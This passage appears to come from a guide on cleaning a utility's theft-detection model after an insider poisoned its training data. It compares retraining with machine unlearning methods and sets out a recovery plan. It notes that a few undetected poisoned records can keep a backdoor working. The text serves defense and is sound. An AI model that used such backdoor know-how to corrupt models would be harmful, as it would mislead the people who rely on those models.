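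Retraining removes only the poison that investigators have found. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* describes experiments in which 1% of the training data had been manipulated. Even after researchers removed 80% of the manipulated records, retraining didn't eliminate the harm. The backdoor results from Spelter and colleagues suggest why. If the utility found 80 of 100 poisoned records in a dataset of a million, the other 20 could still be enough for a backdoor that usually works.

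Some unlearning methods can do better than retraining in this situation because they change the existing model without training it again on the remaining poison. One such method, Selective Synaptic Dampening, weakens the parameters most closely tied to the known bad records. In the same study, it removed one type of backdoor when the researchers knew only 10% of the manipulated data. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) improved on it, reducing the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. However, *MUBox* (2025) found that the success of unlearning varies greatly with the type of poisoning, so a good result against one backdoor is weak evidence about another.

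A client who has only a contractor's finished model may have no training data to correct. *Subtract the Corruption* (Mozafari, Wani and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for this case that needs only a small set of examples with the same kind of corruption. The method nearly eliminated backdoors with little loss of accuracy, but the client has to know or guess what the trigger looks like.

The utility already retrains every month, so it has little reason to rely on unlearning. It can also avoid leaving undiscovered poison in the data by removing everything the suspect could have changed. This means removing 20,000 records for a technician or 100,000 labels for an inspector. Other inspectors could recheck the most valuable labels, such as the recorded thefts, and put them back. If the suspect is an engineer, who can reach every record, the utility has to start from an archived copy of the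 data and rebuild the training program from code that someone else has reviewed. Before it ends the freeze, it should test the new model on the thefts that the old one missed.
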